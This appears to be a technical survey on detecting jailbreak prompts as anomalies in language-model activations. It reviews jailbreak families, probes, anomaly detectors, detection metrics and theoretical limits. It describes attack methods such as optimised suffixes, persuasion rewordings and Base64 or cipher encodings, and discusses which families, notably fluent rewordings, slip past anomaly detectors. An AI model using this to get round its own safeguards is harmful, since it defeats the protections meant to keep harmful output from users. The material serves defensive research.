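# Detecting jailbreak prompts as anomalies in model activation space

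## Jailbreaks, activations and how a detector is scored

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a safety-trained language model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, such as a request for malware or weapons instructions. Jailbreaks exploit gaps in the model's safety training. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences, formally defines the attacker's aim as finding the prompt that maximises the probability that a judge rates the model's response as meeting a harmful objective. Success depends on the response, so a bizarre prompt that produces a refusal has failed as an attack.

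One defence leaves the model unchanged and adds a detector, a separate mechanism that inspects each exchange and blocks suspicious ones. A detector can inspect the prompt before the model runs, the model's internal computation while it runs, or the finished response. Detectors that inspect the computation read activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text at each stage of processing. They are appealing because the text of a disguised request may look nothing like the original but still produce similar activations.

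Such a detector might work for either of two reasons, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Jailbreaks might produce unusual activations, which a detector could flag without any information about harm. Or the activations might still encode that the request is harmful even as the model complies, and a detector could pick up that signal.

### The main families of jailbreak

Researchers classify jailbreaks in several overlapping ways. Wang and colleagues group them mostly by how the attacker produces the prompt, while Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, use seven families based on the mechanism that gets past the model's training. Six kinds matter most for detection:

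- Optimised suffixes: a search procedure appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps altering it until the model complies; the best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's own gradients to choose the changes.
- Persuasion: the attacker rewords the request with appeals to evidence, authority, emotion or urgency.
- Role-play templates: a reusable wrapper tells the model to answer as some character or inside a fiction, and the attacker pastes the request into it.
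- Automated rewriting: a second language model drafts the prompt and revises it in the light of the target's replies.
- Encoding: the attacker hides the request in a cipher, in Base64 (a scheme for writing data as letters and digits), in a language such as Zulu that safety training covers poorly, or inside program code, all of which appear among the attacks tested in *DecipherGuard* (2025).
- Many-turn dialogue: a series of innocent-looking messages leads towards the request, so that no single message need contain all of it.

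Attackers often combine these, role play especially.

The families differ a good deal in how unusual their prompts look. Giarrusso and colleagues describe encoding as a way of creating requests that are out of distribution, meaning unlikely to have been drawn from the same distribution as the text used in safety training. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies such attacks as "mismatched generalization" and separates them from attacks through "competing objectives", where the prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Attacks of the second kind can use ordinary, fluent English, such as a persuasive rewording, and it is far from obvious that this would leave the model in an unusual state.

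### Activations and token positions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard design for such models, first turns each token into a vector and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each vector. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for token t at layer l as

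h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

where h(t, l) is the activation, Attn is the output of the layer's attention component and MLP is the output of a small feed-forward network. (The formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Attention copies information between tokens; the feed-forward network transforms the vector of one token at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Because layers add to it, whatever an early layer has written stays available unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so there is room in it for many kinds of information at once, and a detector has to find the part that bears on safety.

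In the models discussed here, attention runs only backwards, so the activation at a given token can hold information only about that token and the ones before it. Most detectors therefore read activations near the end of the prompt. "The end" is ambiguous, because chat software wraps the user's text in a template with special tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and stops. The last instruction token is the last token of the user's text, while the final prompt token comes after the template's closing tokens, immediately before the model begins its answer.

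Zhao and colleagues gave three models a standard set of harmful requests with and without those few closing tokens, and all three refused less often without them. Llama-2-7B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3%, Llama-3-8B's from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Qwen2-7B's from 98.0% to 81.3%. The user's words were the same in both conditions, so part of the refusal forms after the user has finished. This is why they compute a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the final prompt token.

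Detection also depends on which token's activations are read. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested harmfulness probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations of labelled harmful and harmless text. These probes read only the final prompt token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 95.0% of plainly worded harmful requests but 72.2% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. On OLMo3-7B, the rate fell from 95.0% to 63.6%. Doda then ran the same probes over the earlier tokens of the missed prompts. In all 279 cases, across three models, where the original request could be located inside the template, the probe flagged it there.

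A detector that scored every token and kept the highest score flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. A usable detector must account for how scores change along the prompt.

A detector can also read the response tokens as the model produces them. The response may reveal the intent behind a disguised prompt, but the model will have written part of it before the detector flags a jailbreak, so the system has to stop generation partway or withhold the text.

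### Anomaly detectors and harmfulness probes

An anomaly detector learns what is normal from a model's activations on a reference set of prompts, usually harmless ones. It gives each new prompt a score that increases with the distance between the prompt's activations and those of the reference set. The distance can be a simple measure such as Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the reference set varies in each direction, or it can depend on the prompt's nearest neighbours. The detector requires no examples of attacks, so in principle it can detect attacks that nobody has invented yet.

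Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a detector on this principle from about 40,000 harmless prompts. It uses three separate sentence encoders, which are models that turn a text into a single vector. For each new prompt, it measures where each vector lies relative to its neighbours in the reference set, and a statistical model fitted only to harmless data converts these measurements to an anomaly score. An activation-based detector would use the protected model's own states instead of the sentence encoders' vectors.

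Training a harmfulness probe requires prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The usual method, described in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), is to run both groups of prompts through the model, keep the last token's activation at the last layer, and train a simple classifier to separate the groups while the model stays frozen. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The probe can learn any difference between the two groups in its training data, and harmfulness may be only one of those differences.

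Some designs mix the two approaches. MTK, a detector proposed by Zhang and colleagues, compares each prompt at every layer with a bank of known harmless and harmful requests, and records how harmless and harmful requests interleave among the prompt's neighbours. It then applies an anomaly detector fitted only to the patterns from harmless prompts. MTK needs examples of harmful requests, although it doesn't train on jailbreaks.

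The distinction matters because unusual and harmful are different properties, and a prompt can have either without the other.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form | An everyday question about cooking or spreadsheets | A harmful request in plain words, or a fluent persuasive rewording of it |
| Unusual form | The same everyday question in Base64, or inside a role-play template | A harmful request in a cipher, or with an optimised suffix |

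An ideal detector of unusual form would flag the bottom row, and an ideal harmfulness probe would flag the right-hand column. Missing plainly worded harmful requests matters less for an anomaly detector, since the model usually refuses them by itself. The serious gap is fluent rewordings that succeed. Ganguly and colleagues would say this gap is small. In their view, adversarial prompts are out of distribution by definition because they have to depart from natural language to work. For persuasion attacks, that is a hypothesis that only measurement can settle. Whether a prompt is unusual also depends on the reference set. If the set consists of cooking and spreadsheet questions, a plain question about explosives is unusual just because of its subject, and so is a harmless one about tax law.

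The bottom-left cell is already a problem in practice. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of safety filters, every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged on average more than 25% of harmless prompts written in the form of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, detected 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of these harmless prompts. These filters work on text, but detectors that use activations could make the same mistake. Harmfulness probes have a similar problem in the top-left cell. Wang, Wei and their co-authors found that probes flagged 40–80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process.

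### False positives, recall and rare attacks

Nearly every detector gives each prompt a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a prompt counts as an attack. Recall is the share of attacks that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so recall means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt.

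A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose, as an idealised example, that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that attack scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random attack score and a random harmless score then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. This probability is the AUROC, about 0.92. But a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, which is above the mean attack score, and only about 37% of attacks exceed it. Ganguly and colleagues instead report the false positive rate at 95% recall, which is about 36% in this example.

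Real detectors can do worse than the idealised curves. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors based on internal signals, using four models and twelve sets of jailbreaks. The highest mean AUROC was 0.962, for MTK on Llama-3-8B. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, that detector caught 17.4% of attacks on average, whereas two normal curves with the same AUROC would give about 57%. The highest mean recall of any internal detector on any model at that setting was 41.6%.

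Part of the reason is that attacks from one family can have similar scores just below the threshold. On Llama-2-7B, MTK's recall on one family of suffix attacks rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Averaging recall over families hides such jumps.

The false positive rate depends on which harmless prompts the operator used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. When they applied it to messages from real users, the rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. They also caution that recall in their tests is the share of attack prompts flagged, not of harmful answers prevented, since some of those prompts would have failed anyway.

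When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. It catches 900 attacks but also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which is 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) includes the same calculation and shows that cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while holding recall at 90% raises the real share to about 47%. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not change with the proportion of attacks in the traffic.

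Applying the same traffic to the idealised detector with an AUROC of 0.92 gives the following.

| False positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 639 | 49,950 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 37% | 372 | 9,990 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 138 | 999 | 12% |

Experiments on a related problem, detecting language-model agents that an attacker has hijacked, showed the same pattern in measured scores. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set for 80% recall and attacks making up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. A service can tolerate a much higher false positive rate if it sends flagged prompts to a second, more expensive check than if every alarm blocks a user.

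## What theory says an anomaly score can show

What an anomaly score can show depends on the geometry of data with thousands of dimensions and on how much attacks differ from harmless prompts. Some limits are mathematical and apply to any model.

### Distance scaled by variation

Let a reference set of activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation x is

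D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in directions where the reference set varies more. If the entries are uncorrelated, the formula amounts to dividing each entry's deviation by its standard deviation and then computing an ordinary distance.

If activations have only two entries, uncorrelated, with mean 0 and standard deviations 2 and 0.5, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. Mahalanobis distance divides each entry by its standard deviation, so it is 2/2 = 1 for the first point and 2/0.5 = 4 for the second. If the reference set is Gaussian, about 61% of it lies farther out than the first point and only 0.03% farther out than the second. In a comparison on real text by Ganguly and colleagues, this scaling raised the AUROC for toxic sentences from 0.733 to 0.944.

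The scaling requires an estimate of Σ. In Llama-2-7B, activations have 4,096 entries, so Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. An estimate from fewer than 4,097 prompts has no inverse, so a detector must then discard dimensions or adjust the matrix. The scaling can also make attacks harder to detect if harmless prompts vary widely in the direction that separates them from attacks, because Mahalanobis distance shrinks differences in that direction.

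### The typical set

In high dimensions, random points almost never fall near the point of highest density. For example, a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions has independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of a random point from the mean is the sum of the 4,096 squared entries, so it averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5. The distance is therefore about 64, and nearly every point lies between 62 and 66. The density at the mean is e²⁰⁴⁸ times the density at distance 64, but the region near the mean has so little volume that it contains almost none of the probability.

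The thin shell at distance 64 is the distribution's typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) defines this set as the points whose negative log density is within some small ε of its average value. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this means ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the mean.

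A detector that flags only low densities, or only large Mahalanobis distances, would give the mean the most normal score possible. Nalisnick and colleagues describe an example of this problem with real data, in which a generative model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, although it never generated anything resembling a house number. They propose a two-sided test that flags densities that are either too high or too low, but it still misses anomalies whose typical set falls inside the model's. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that typical sets are hard to define usefully beyond simple cases such as independent entries, and the entries of an activation are rarely independent.

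A two-sided threshold does not help detect an attack that lies on the shell in an unusual direction. Suppose that attacks have the same distribution as harmless prompts, except for a shift of three standard deviations in one direction. The shift raises the average squared distance by 9, but squared distance already varies among harmless prompts with a standard deviation of 90.5. A detector based on total distance, which sums over all directions, would have an AUROC of about 0.53, close to guessing. A harmfulness probe that had learned the right direction from labelled examples would reach about 0.98 on the same activations.

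Density scores also depend on how the data is represented. If an invertible function stretches the volume around a point tenfold, the density there falls tenfold, even though the function preserves all the information. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) uses this fact to construct changes of coordinates that give every point the same density, or reverse the ranking of points from most to least dense. The result applies even when the detector has the exact density, so better estimation does not remove the problem.

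Mahalanobis distance stays the same under an invertible linear change of coordinates, because the covariance changes along with the data. But transformer layers are nonlinear, so the same prompt can score as ordinary at one layer and extreme at the next. We cannot tell from harmless reference data alone which layer to use.

### A limit on every detector

However a detector computes its scores, its decisions amount to a set A of prompts that it flags. Let P be the distribution of harmless prompts and Q the distribution of attacks. The false positive rate is then P(A) and the recall is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between their probabilities for any one set:

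TV(P, Q) = max over all sets B of |Q(B) − P(B)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same prompt. Since A is one of the sets in the comparison, Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed TV(P, Q), and therefore

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV(P, Q)

If the total variation distance between the distributions of harmless prompts and attacks is 0.6, no detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch more than 61% of attacks. Catching 95% of them would require flagging at least 35% of harmless prompts.

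The best achievable recall can be far below this ceiling. Suppose that 60% of attacks use a form that harmless prompts never take and the other 40% are indistinguishable from harmless prompts. The total variation distance is 0.6, and the best detector catches 60.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.80. If instead the best detector's scores for attacks and harmless prompts follow normal distributions of equal width, with the attack mean 1.68 standard deviations higher, the total variation distance is again 0.6 and the AUROC rises to 0.88, but recall at 1% false positives is only about 26%. The bound also holds separately for each family of jailbreak, so an attacker who can choose among families has reason to pick the one closest to harmless prompts.

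A detector that reads a model's activations cannot do better than the best possible detector that reads the prompts. For a fixed model, the activation is a function f of the prompt, so flagging a set of activations is the same as flagging every prompt that f maps into that set. But the model's computation can make attacks easier to distinguish from harmless prompts. If the model decodes a request in Base64, for instance, a simple linear classifier on the activations may be enough, whereas a text filter would need its own decoder.

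The upper limit on detection may well be high for jailbreaks. If every attack is recognizably harmful from its wording, attacks and harmless prompts never have the same text, so TV(P, Q) equals 1 and the bound allows a perfect detector. The two distributions overlap when the same words could come from a harmless or a malicious user, such as a question about lethal doses that a nurse or a poisoner might ask. A set that separates fluent jailbreaks from harmless prompts may therefore exist, but the difficulty is finding it without having seen an attack.

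### Learning from harmless examples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study when an algorithm can learn to detect anomalies from samples of normal data alone, which here would be harmless prompts. As the number of samples grows, the detector's expected error must approach the lowest error possible within its class of detectors. This must hold for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions in a stated collection, because the algorithm has no information about which anomalies will come.

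The detectors considered here treat all normal data as one class and use standard neural networks. For these detectors, no algorithm meets the requirement if the collection contains even one pair of normal and anomalous distributions that overlap. When an input could come from either distribution, the best decision depends on how common anomalies are, and a detector can't learn that from normal data.

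Removing the overlap does not guarantee success. After the algorithm has seen any finite number of harmless prompts, a new prompt might be harmless or an attack, and the collection contains pairs of distributions that fit each possibility. The formal result assumes that the detectors have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), that some detector in the class can flag any given input, and that the number of inputs a detector may accept has no upper limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, adds impossibility results for AUROC, so switching to a measure without a threshold does not avoid the problem.

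Fang and colleagues also prove that sufficiently large networks can succeed on non-overlapping data if the set of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of bounded length meet this condition, but the guarantee is of no practical use for them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and without further assumptions the reference set would have to contain most of those that harmless users might send.

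More useful guarantees come from assumptions about structure. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) allows the number of samples needed to depend on the distribution instead of being fixed in advance. This helps under some assumptions but not others.

| What one assumes about harmless and attack inputs | Can an algorithm learn to detect attacks from harmless inputs alone? | Source |
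|---|---|---|
| They overlap | No, for one-class detectors built from standard neural networks | Fang and colleagues |
| They do not overlap | Not in general, even with the relaxed requirement | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes; a sample size fixed in advance suffices if the harmless region has a known maximum width | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Yes, with the same condition for a fixed sample size | Garov and Chaudhuri |
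| They do not overlap, and harmless inputs have a continuous distribution over a convex region | Yes, but no sample size fixed in advance suffices for every distribution | Garov and Chaudhuri |

If every attack lies more than a distance τ from every harmless input, a detector can catch all attacks by accepting a new input only when it lies within τ of some harmless reference example. Its false positives become rarer as the reference examples fill the harmless region.

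Filling that region can take a huge number of examples. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian above, two random points are about 90 apart, and even the nearest of 40,000 reference points would typically be about 87 from a new one. The detector would reject almost every harmless input unless the gap were at least that wide. Fewer examples are needed if real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions.

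Only experiments can show whether jailbreaks leave such a gap, and the answer probably differs between families of jailbreak. Fang and colleagues associate a clear gap with anomalies that differ from normal data in both meaning and style, and they warn that anomalies similar to normal data in either respect may overlap with it. Ciphers and random-looking suffixes differ greatly from harmless prompts, at least in style. A persuasive rewording is much closer to them in style, so the theory gives no assurance that a detector trained on harmless prompts will flag it.

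### Robust detection and robust classification

Learnability concerns attacks drawn from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can search for an input that defeats a particular detector. The best-known theoretical result about such adaptive attacks comes from image classification. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Many researchers hoped that detecting these images would be easier than classifying them correctly.

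Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are equivalent up to a factor of two in the size of the alteration and the amount of computation. Suppose that a detector either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of an original, and correctly labels the original. One can then build a classifier that correctly labels every image within ε/2, as follows:

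1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it assigns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within distance ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and output the label of that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original image lies within ε/2 of the perturbed image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, by the triangle inequality, so the detector labels it correctly. The search is usually far too slow to run, but the construction needs no extra training data. Since computing power does not seem to limit robust classifiers, Tramèr argues that claims of robust detection deserve as much suspicion as equivalent claims about classification.

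He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied classifiers much better than the best available. One detector's reported 75% accuracy at distance 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at distance 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks designed for particular detectors broke many of them. Many of these defences were statistical tests on a network's internal features, similar to the anomaly detectors proposed for language models.

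The theorem transfers poorly to prompts because it assumes that a small alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. That is reasonable for slight changes in pixel values, but changing one word of a prompt can turn a question about killing a computer process into one about killing a person. Conversely, a role-play template can add hundreds of tokens to a request, and a paraphrase can replace every word, without changing the harmful purpose. The number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another obeys the triangle inequality, but a limit large enough to include most jailbreaks would also include prompts with quite different correct answers. Tramèr notes a related difficulty with adversarial patches, which are small altered regions pasted into an image, because the usual measure of their size does not obey the triangle inequality.

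Another difference is that an image classifier that rejects an altered picture of a cat has still failed to label the cat, whereas refusing a harmful request is the right response. The theorem therefore sets no comparable limit on jailbreak detectors. The history of the 14 detectors is still a reason to discount high scores against fixed attacks.

### The argument that jailbreaks must be anomalous

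None of these results establishes that jailbreaks are anomalous. The view that they must be, which Ganguly and colleagues hold, draws on the way safety training works. One can set the argument out as follows:

1. Safety training covers the ordinary ways of making a harmful request, so the model refuses those.
2. A successful attack must therefore lie outside what the training covered.
3. A prompt outside that coverage produces activations far from those of a reference set of normal prompts.

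It is roughly true that training covers ordinary requests, since the models that Zhao and colleagues tested refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. But the models refused less often without the chat template's closing tokens, so coverage also depends on the format around a request, and it is incomplete even in the normal format.

Those holes undermine the claim that a successful attack must lie outside the coverage. Suppose a model refuses 96% of ordinary rewordings of some request and the outcomes are independent. An attacker who tries 50 rewordings then has an 87% chance that at least one works, and each is ordinary language. Successful rewordings make up 4% of the total, so a detector of unusual form that flags 1% of all rewordings can flag at most a quarter of the successful ones. This limit doesn't apply to a harmfulness probe, which is meant to flag every rewording. Jailbreaks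 that work through competing objectives are another exception to the claim, since they can succeed with text much like the training text.

If coverage were defined as whatever the model refuses, every successful attack would lie outside it by definition. But we could then no longer infer from an attack's being outside coverage how unusual its prompt is.

Safety training uses harmful requests paired with refusals, while an anomaly detector's reference set usually consists of harmless prompts. A harmful request inside a fluent short story might be rare in the safety training data but resemble many prompts in the reference set. Setting the threshold carefully cannot correct this. Conformal p-values, which rank each new score among those of held-out harmless prompts, can control the false positive rate but do not guarantee any level of recall.

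The weakest step in the argument is the one from a gap in safety training coverage to unusual activations. A model can map very different prompts to similar activations, and must do so to some extent to respond alike to different wordings of a question. Also, if the model's refusal depends on a particular direction in its activations, an attack that produces compliance has probably moved the activation along that direction towards the values typical of harmless requests. The activation may still be unusual in other directions, but a gap in safety training gives no reason to expect the deviation to be large enough to stand out from the ordinary variation among harmless prompts.

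## Where jailbreak prompts lie in activation space

Most families of jailbreak produce activations that are easy to distinguish from those of everyday instructions, usually most easily in the middle and later layers. Results conflict when jailbreaks are compared with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Nearly all the evidence comes from recording activations without changing them, so it shows where jailbreaks lie but only suggests why the model complies.

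### Between the harmless and harmful clusters

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of where jailbreak prompts lie in activation space. The researchers took 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests of similar length and format, and recorded the last layer's activation at the last input token. They then reduced each activation to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. On Llama-2-7B, the harmless and harmful requests formed separate clusters.

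Next they attacked the model with 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and placed the resulting prompts on the same plane. They used three attacks: GCG, which adds an optimised suffix; AutoDAN, which evolves a fluent prompt from handwritten jailbreaks; and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. The table gives the average distance from the harmless cluster's centre on Llama-2-7B. Distance is measured along the line joining the two centres, which are 90.5 units apart.

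| Prompts | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Failed attacks | 72.6 | 74.9 | 37.5 |
| Successful attacks | 45.5 | 46.1 | 28.9 |

For each attack, successful prompts lay closer to the harmless centre than failed ones. The same was true on the two larger Llama models, but some groups of successful prompts are tiny. PAIR succeeded only six times on Llama-2-7B, and AutoDAN only once on Llama-3-8B. On Gemma-7B, PAIR's successes lay slightly farther from the harmless centre than its failures. The two clusters also overlapped much more on Gemma-7B, where the difference between them accounted for 8% of the total variance, compared with at least 43% on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's lack of explicit safety training.

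A prompt's position on this line does not by itself determine whether it succeeds. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR's failed prompts were closer to the harmless centre than GCG's successful ones, so a threshold that separated success from failure for one attack would misclassify prompts from the other.

On average, the successful prompts lie farther from the harmless centre than a typical harmless request does. The reported variances imply that a typical request is about 19 units from the centre of its own cluster on the plane. The average successful GCG prompt is more than twice that far from the harmless centre, in the gap between the clusters, and the average successful PAIR prompt is only about one and a half times as far. This fits the expectation that fluent rewordings are less unusual than optimised suffixes, although six prompts are very little evidence.

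The plane also doesn't show most of the ways a jailbreak could be unusual. Lin and colleagues fitted the PCA only to the plain requests, so a jailbreak that deviates in a direction in which those requests hardly vary can still land in the middle of the plot. Even for the plain requests, the two dimensions cover only 50% of the variance. Differences in the text can also be lost in the plot. The successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts have almost the same average position on the line, although a filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, caught 99% of the GCG prompts and none of the AutoDAN prompts.

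Matching the plain requests for length and format makes it more likely that the line between the clusters represents harmfulness. But the jailbreaks are not matched to those requests, so a long role-play template could shift the activation towards the harmless side through its length or style, even if the model's internal estimate of harm stayed the same.

The pattern is less clear when more families of jailbreak are compared. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for seven families in three dimensions, alongside each of four harmless reference sets. The families spread over different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Dang and colleagues caution that such projections cannot settle whether the full activation space contains a shared safety direction. The projections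 also cannot settle whether the groups really overlap, because groups that coincide in three dimensions may be far apart in the other 4,093.

### Neighbours from layer to layer

A single layer gives only a snapshot of the model's computation. MTK (short for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) uses every layer, and Zhang and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference requests through the model, and store the activation of the final input token at every layer.
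2. For a new prompt, take the activation at the same token and, at each layer, sort all 1,600 references by their Euclidean distance from it.
3. Find the ten nearest harmless references and average their positions in the sorted list. If the ten nearest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If 40 harmful references come first and ten harmless ones follow, it is 45.5.
4. Put the averages for all layers in order. For Llama-2-7B this gives a path of 32 numbers, which replaces 32 vectors of 4,096 entries each.
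5. Score the path with an isolation forest fitted only to the paths of harmless prompts. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen entries, and a path that ends up alone after few splits counts as anomalous.

Ranking discards the distances. A prompt extremely far from every reference gets the same rank as one right beside a harmless reference, if harmless references are the nearest in both cases. An alarm from MTK therefore means that a prompt has an unusual mix of neighbours as it passes through the model, not necessarily that its activations are far from normal. Although the last step is an anomaly detector, its input is closer to that of a harmfulness probe, since it depends on how near the prompt comes to harmful requests.

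In every layer, harmless prompts lie mostly near other harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that jailbreaks lie nearer to harmful requests in shallow layers and move closer to harmless ones in deeper layers. They explain this by treating a jailbreak as a harmful request combined with a wrapper that induces the model to answer. Shallow layers mostly represent individual words and phrases, so the request dominates there. Deeper layers represent the prompt as a whole, so the wrapper has more influence.

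Their detailed account, which they illustrate with AutoDAN, is more complicated. Activations stay relatively clustered in layers 0 to 9, the jailbreaks come closest to harmful requests in layers 16 to 20, and they drift towards the harmless side after about layer 22. All four models in the study have 32 layers, so the closest approach is in the middle of the network. The jailbreaks can also cross between the two sides several times, at points that vary with the model and the attack. The late drift is consistent with the map by Lin and colleagues, which covers only the last layer.

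Early layers contribute less to detection than later ones. Zhang and colleagues found that MTK performed better with layers 16 to 31 than with layers 0 to 15, and best with all the layers.

Across ten attacks, MTK's mean AUROC was 0.940 on Llama-2-7B, 0.944 on Llama-3-8B, 0.953 on Mistral-7B and 0.923 on Vicuna-7B. Its AUROC on persuasion attacks was between 0.891 and 0.944, although theory gave little reason to expect a detector to catch them. They were the hardest of the ten to detect on Llama-3-8B, but only by a modest margin. This suggests that even fluent persuasive prompts have different neighbours in activation space from ordinary prompts, at least when the comparison includes harmful requests.

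Recall on GCG attacks was 93% at a 5% false positive rate, 74% at 1%, and only 19% at 0.1%. The 74% recall is much higher than the 17.4% average that Tehabsim and colleagues found across many attacks, but GCG is a single attack with relatively conspicuous suffixes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Such prompts usually raise the false positive rate. With the threshold set for 5% false positives on ordinary instructions, MTK flagged only 2% of the alarming but harmless prompts while catching 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B. However, a quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts were also of this kind and came from OR-Bench, the same benchmark as the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues had also removed the prompts that the model refused. The 2% is therefore an estimate for sensitive questions that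 are similar to MTK's references and that the model already answers. A service whose users ask about other sensitive subjects might see more false alarms.

The harmful data overlap in a similar way. AdvBench supplied both some of the harmful references and the requests behind the attacks, even though Zhang and colleagues say that their reference and test data come from different datasets. A jailbreak might then have harmful neighbours only because it shares a topic or phrasing with them. A check by Zhang and colleagues reduces this concern. With harmless references from Dolly, the curated instruction set, MTK had an AUROC of 0.879 when the harmful references came from AdvBench and 0.929 when they came from SafeRLHF, a separate collection.

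The choice of harmless references mattered more in that check. With the SafeRLHF references unchanged, replacing Dolly with UltraChat, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, lowered the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.818. Adding more references did not always help. The average AUROC on three attacks rose from 0.838 with 200 references of each kind to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600. The default size was the best on the attacks used for evaluation, so the main results may slightly overstate performance.

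### Similar magnitudes, different patterns

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared the magnitudes of activations from jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They calculated each activation's magnitude (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and averaged it at every layer and token position. The averages for the two kinds of prompt looked broadly alike, especially on Llama and Mistral models, but subtracting one from the other revealed small differences that recurred at particular layers and positions.

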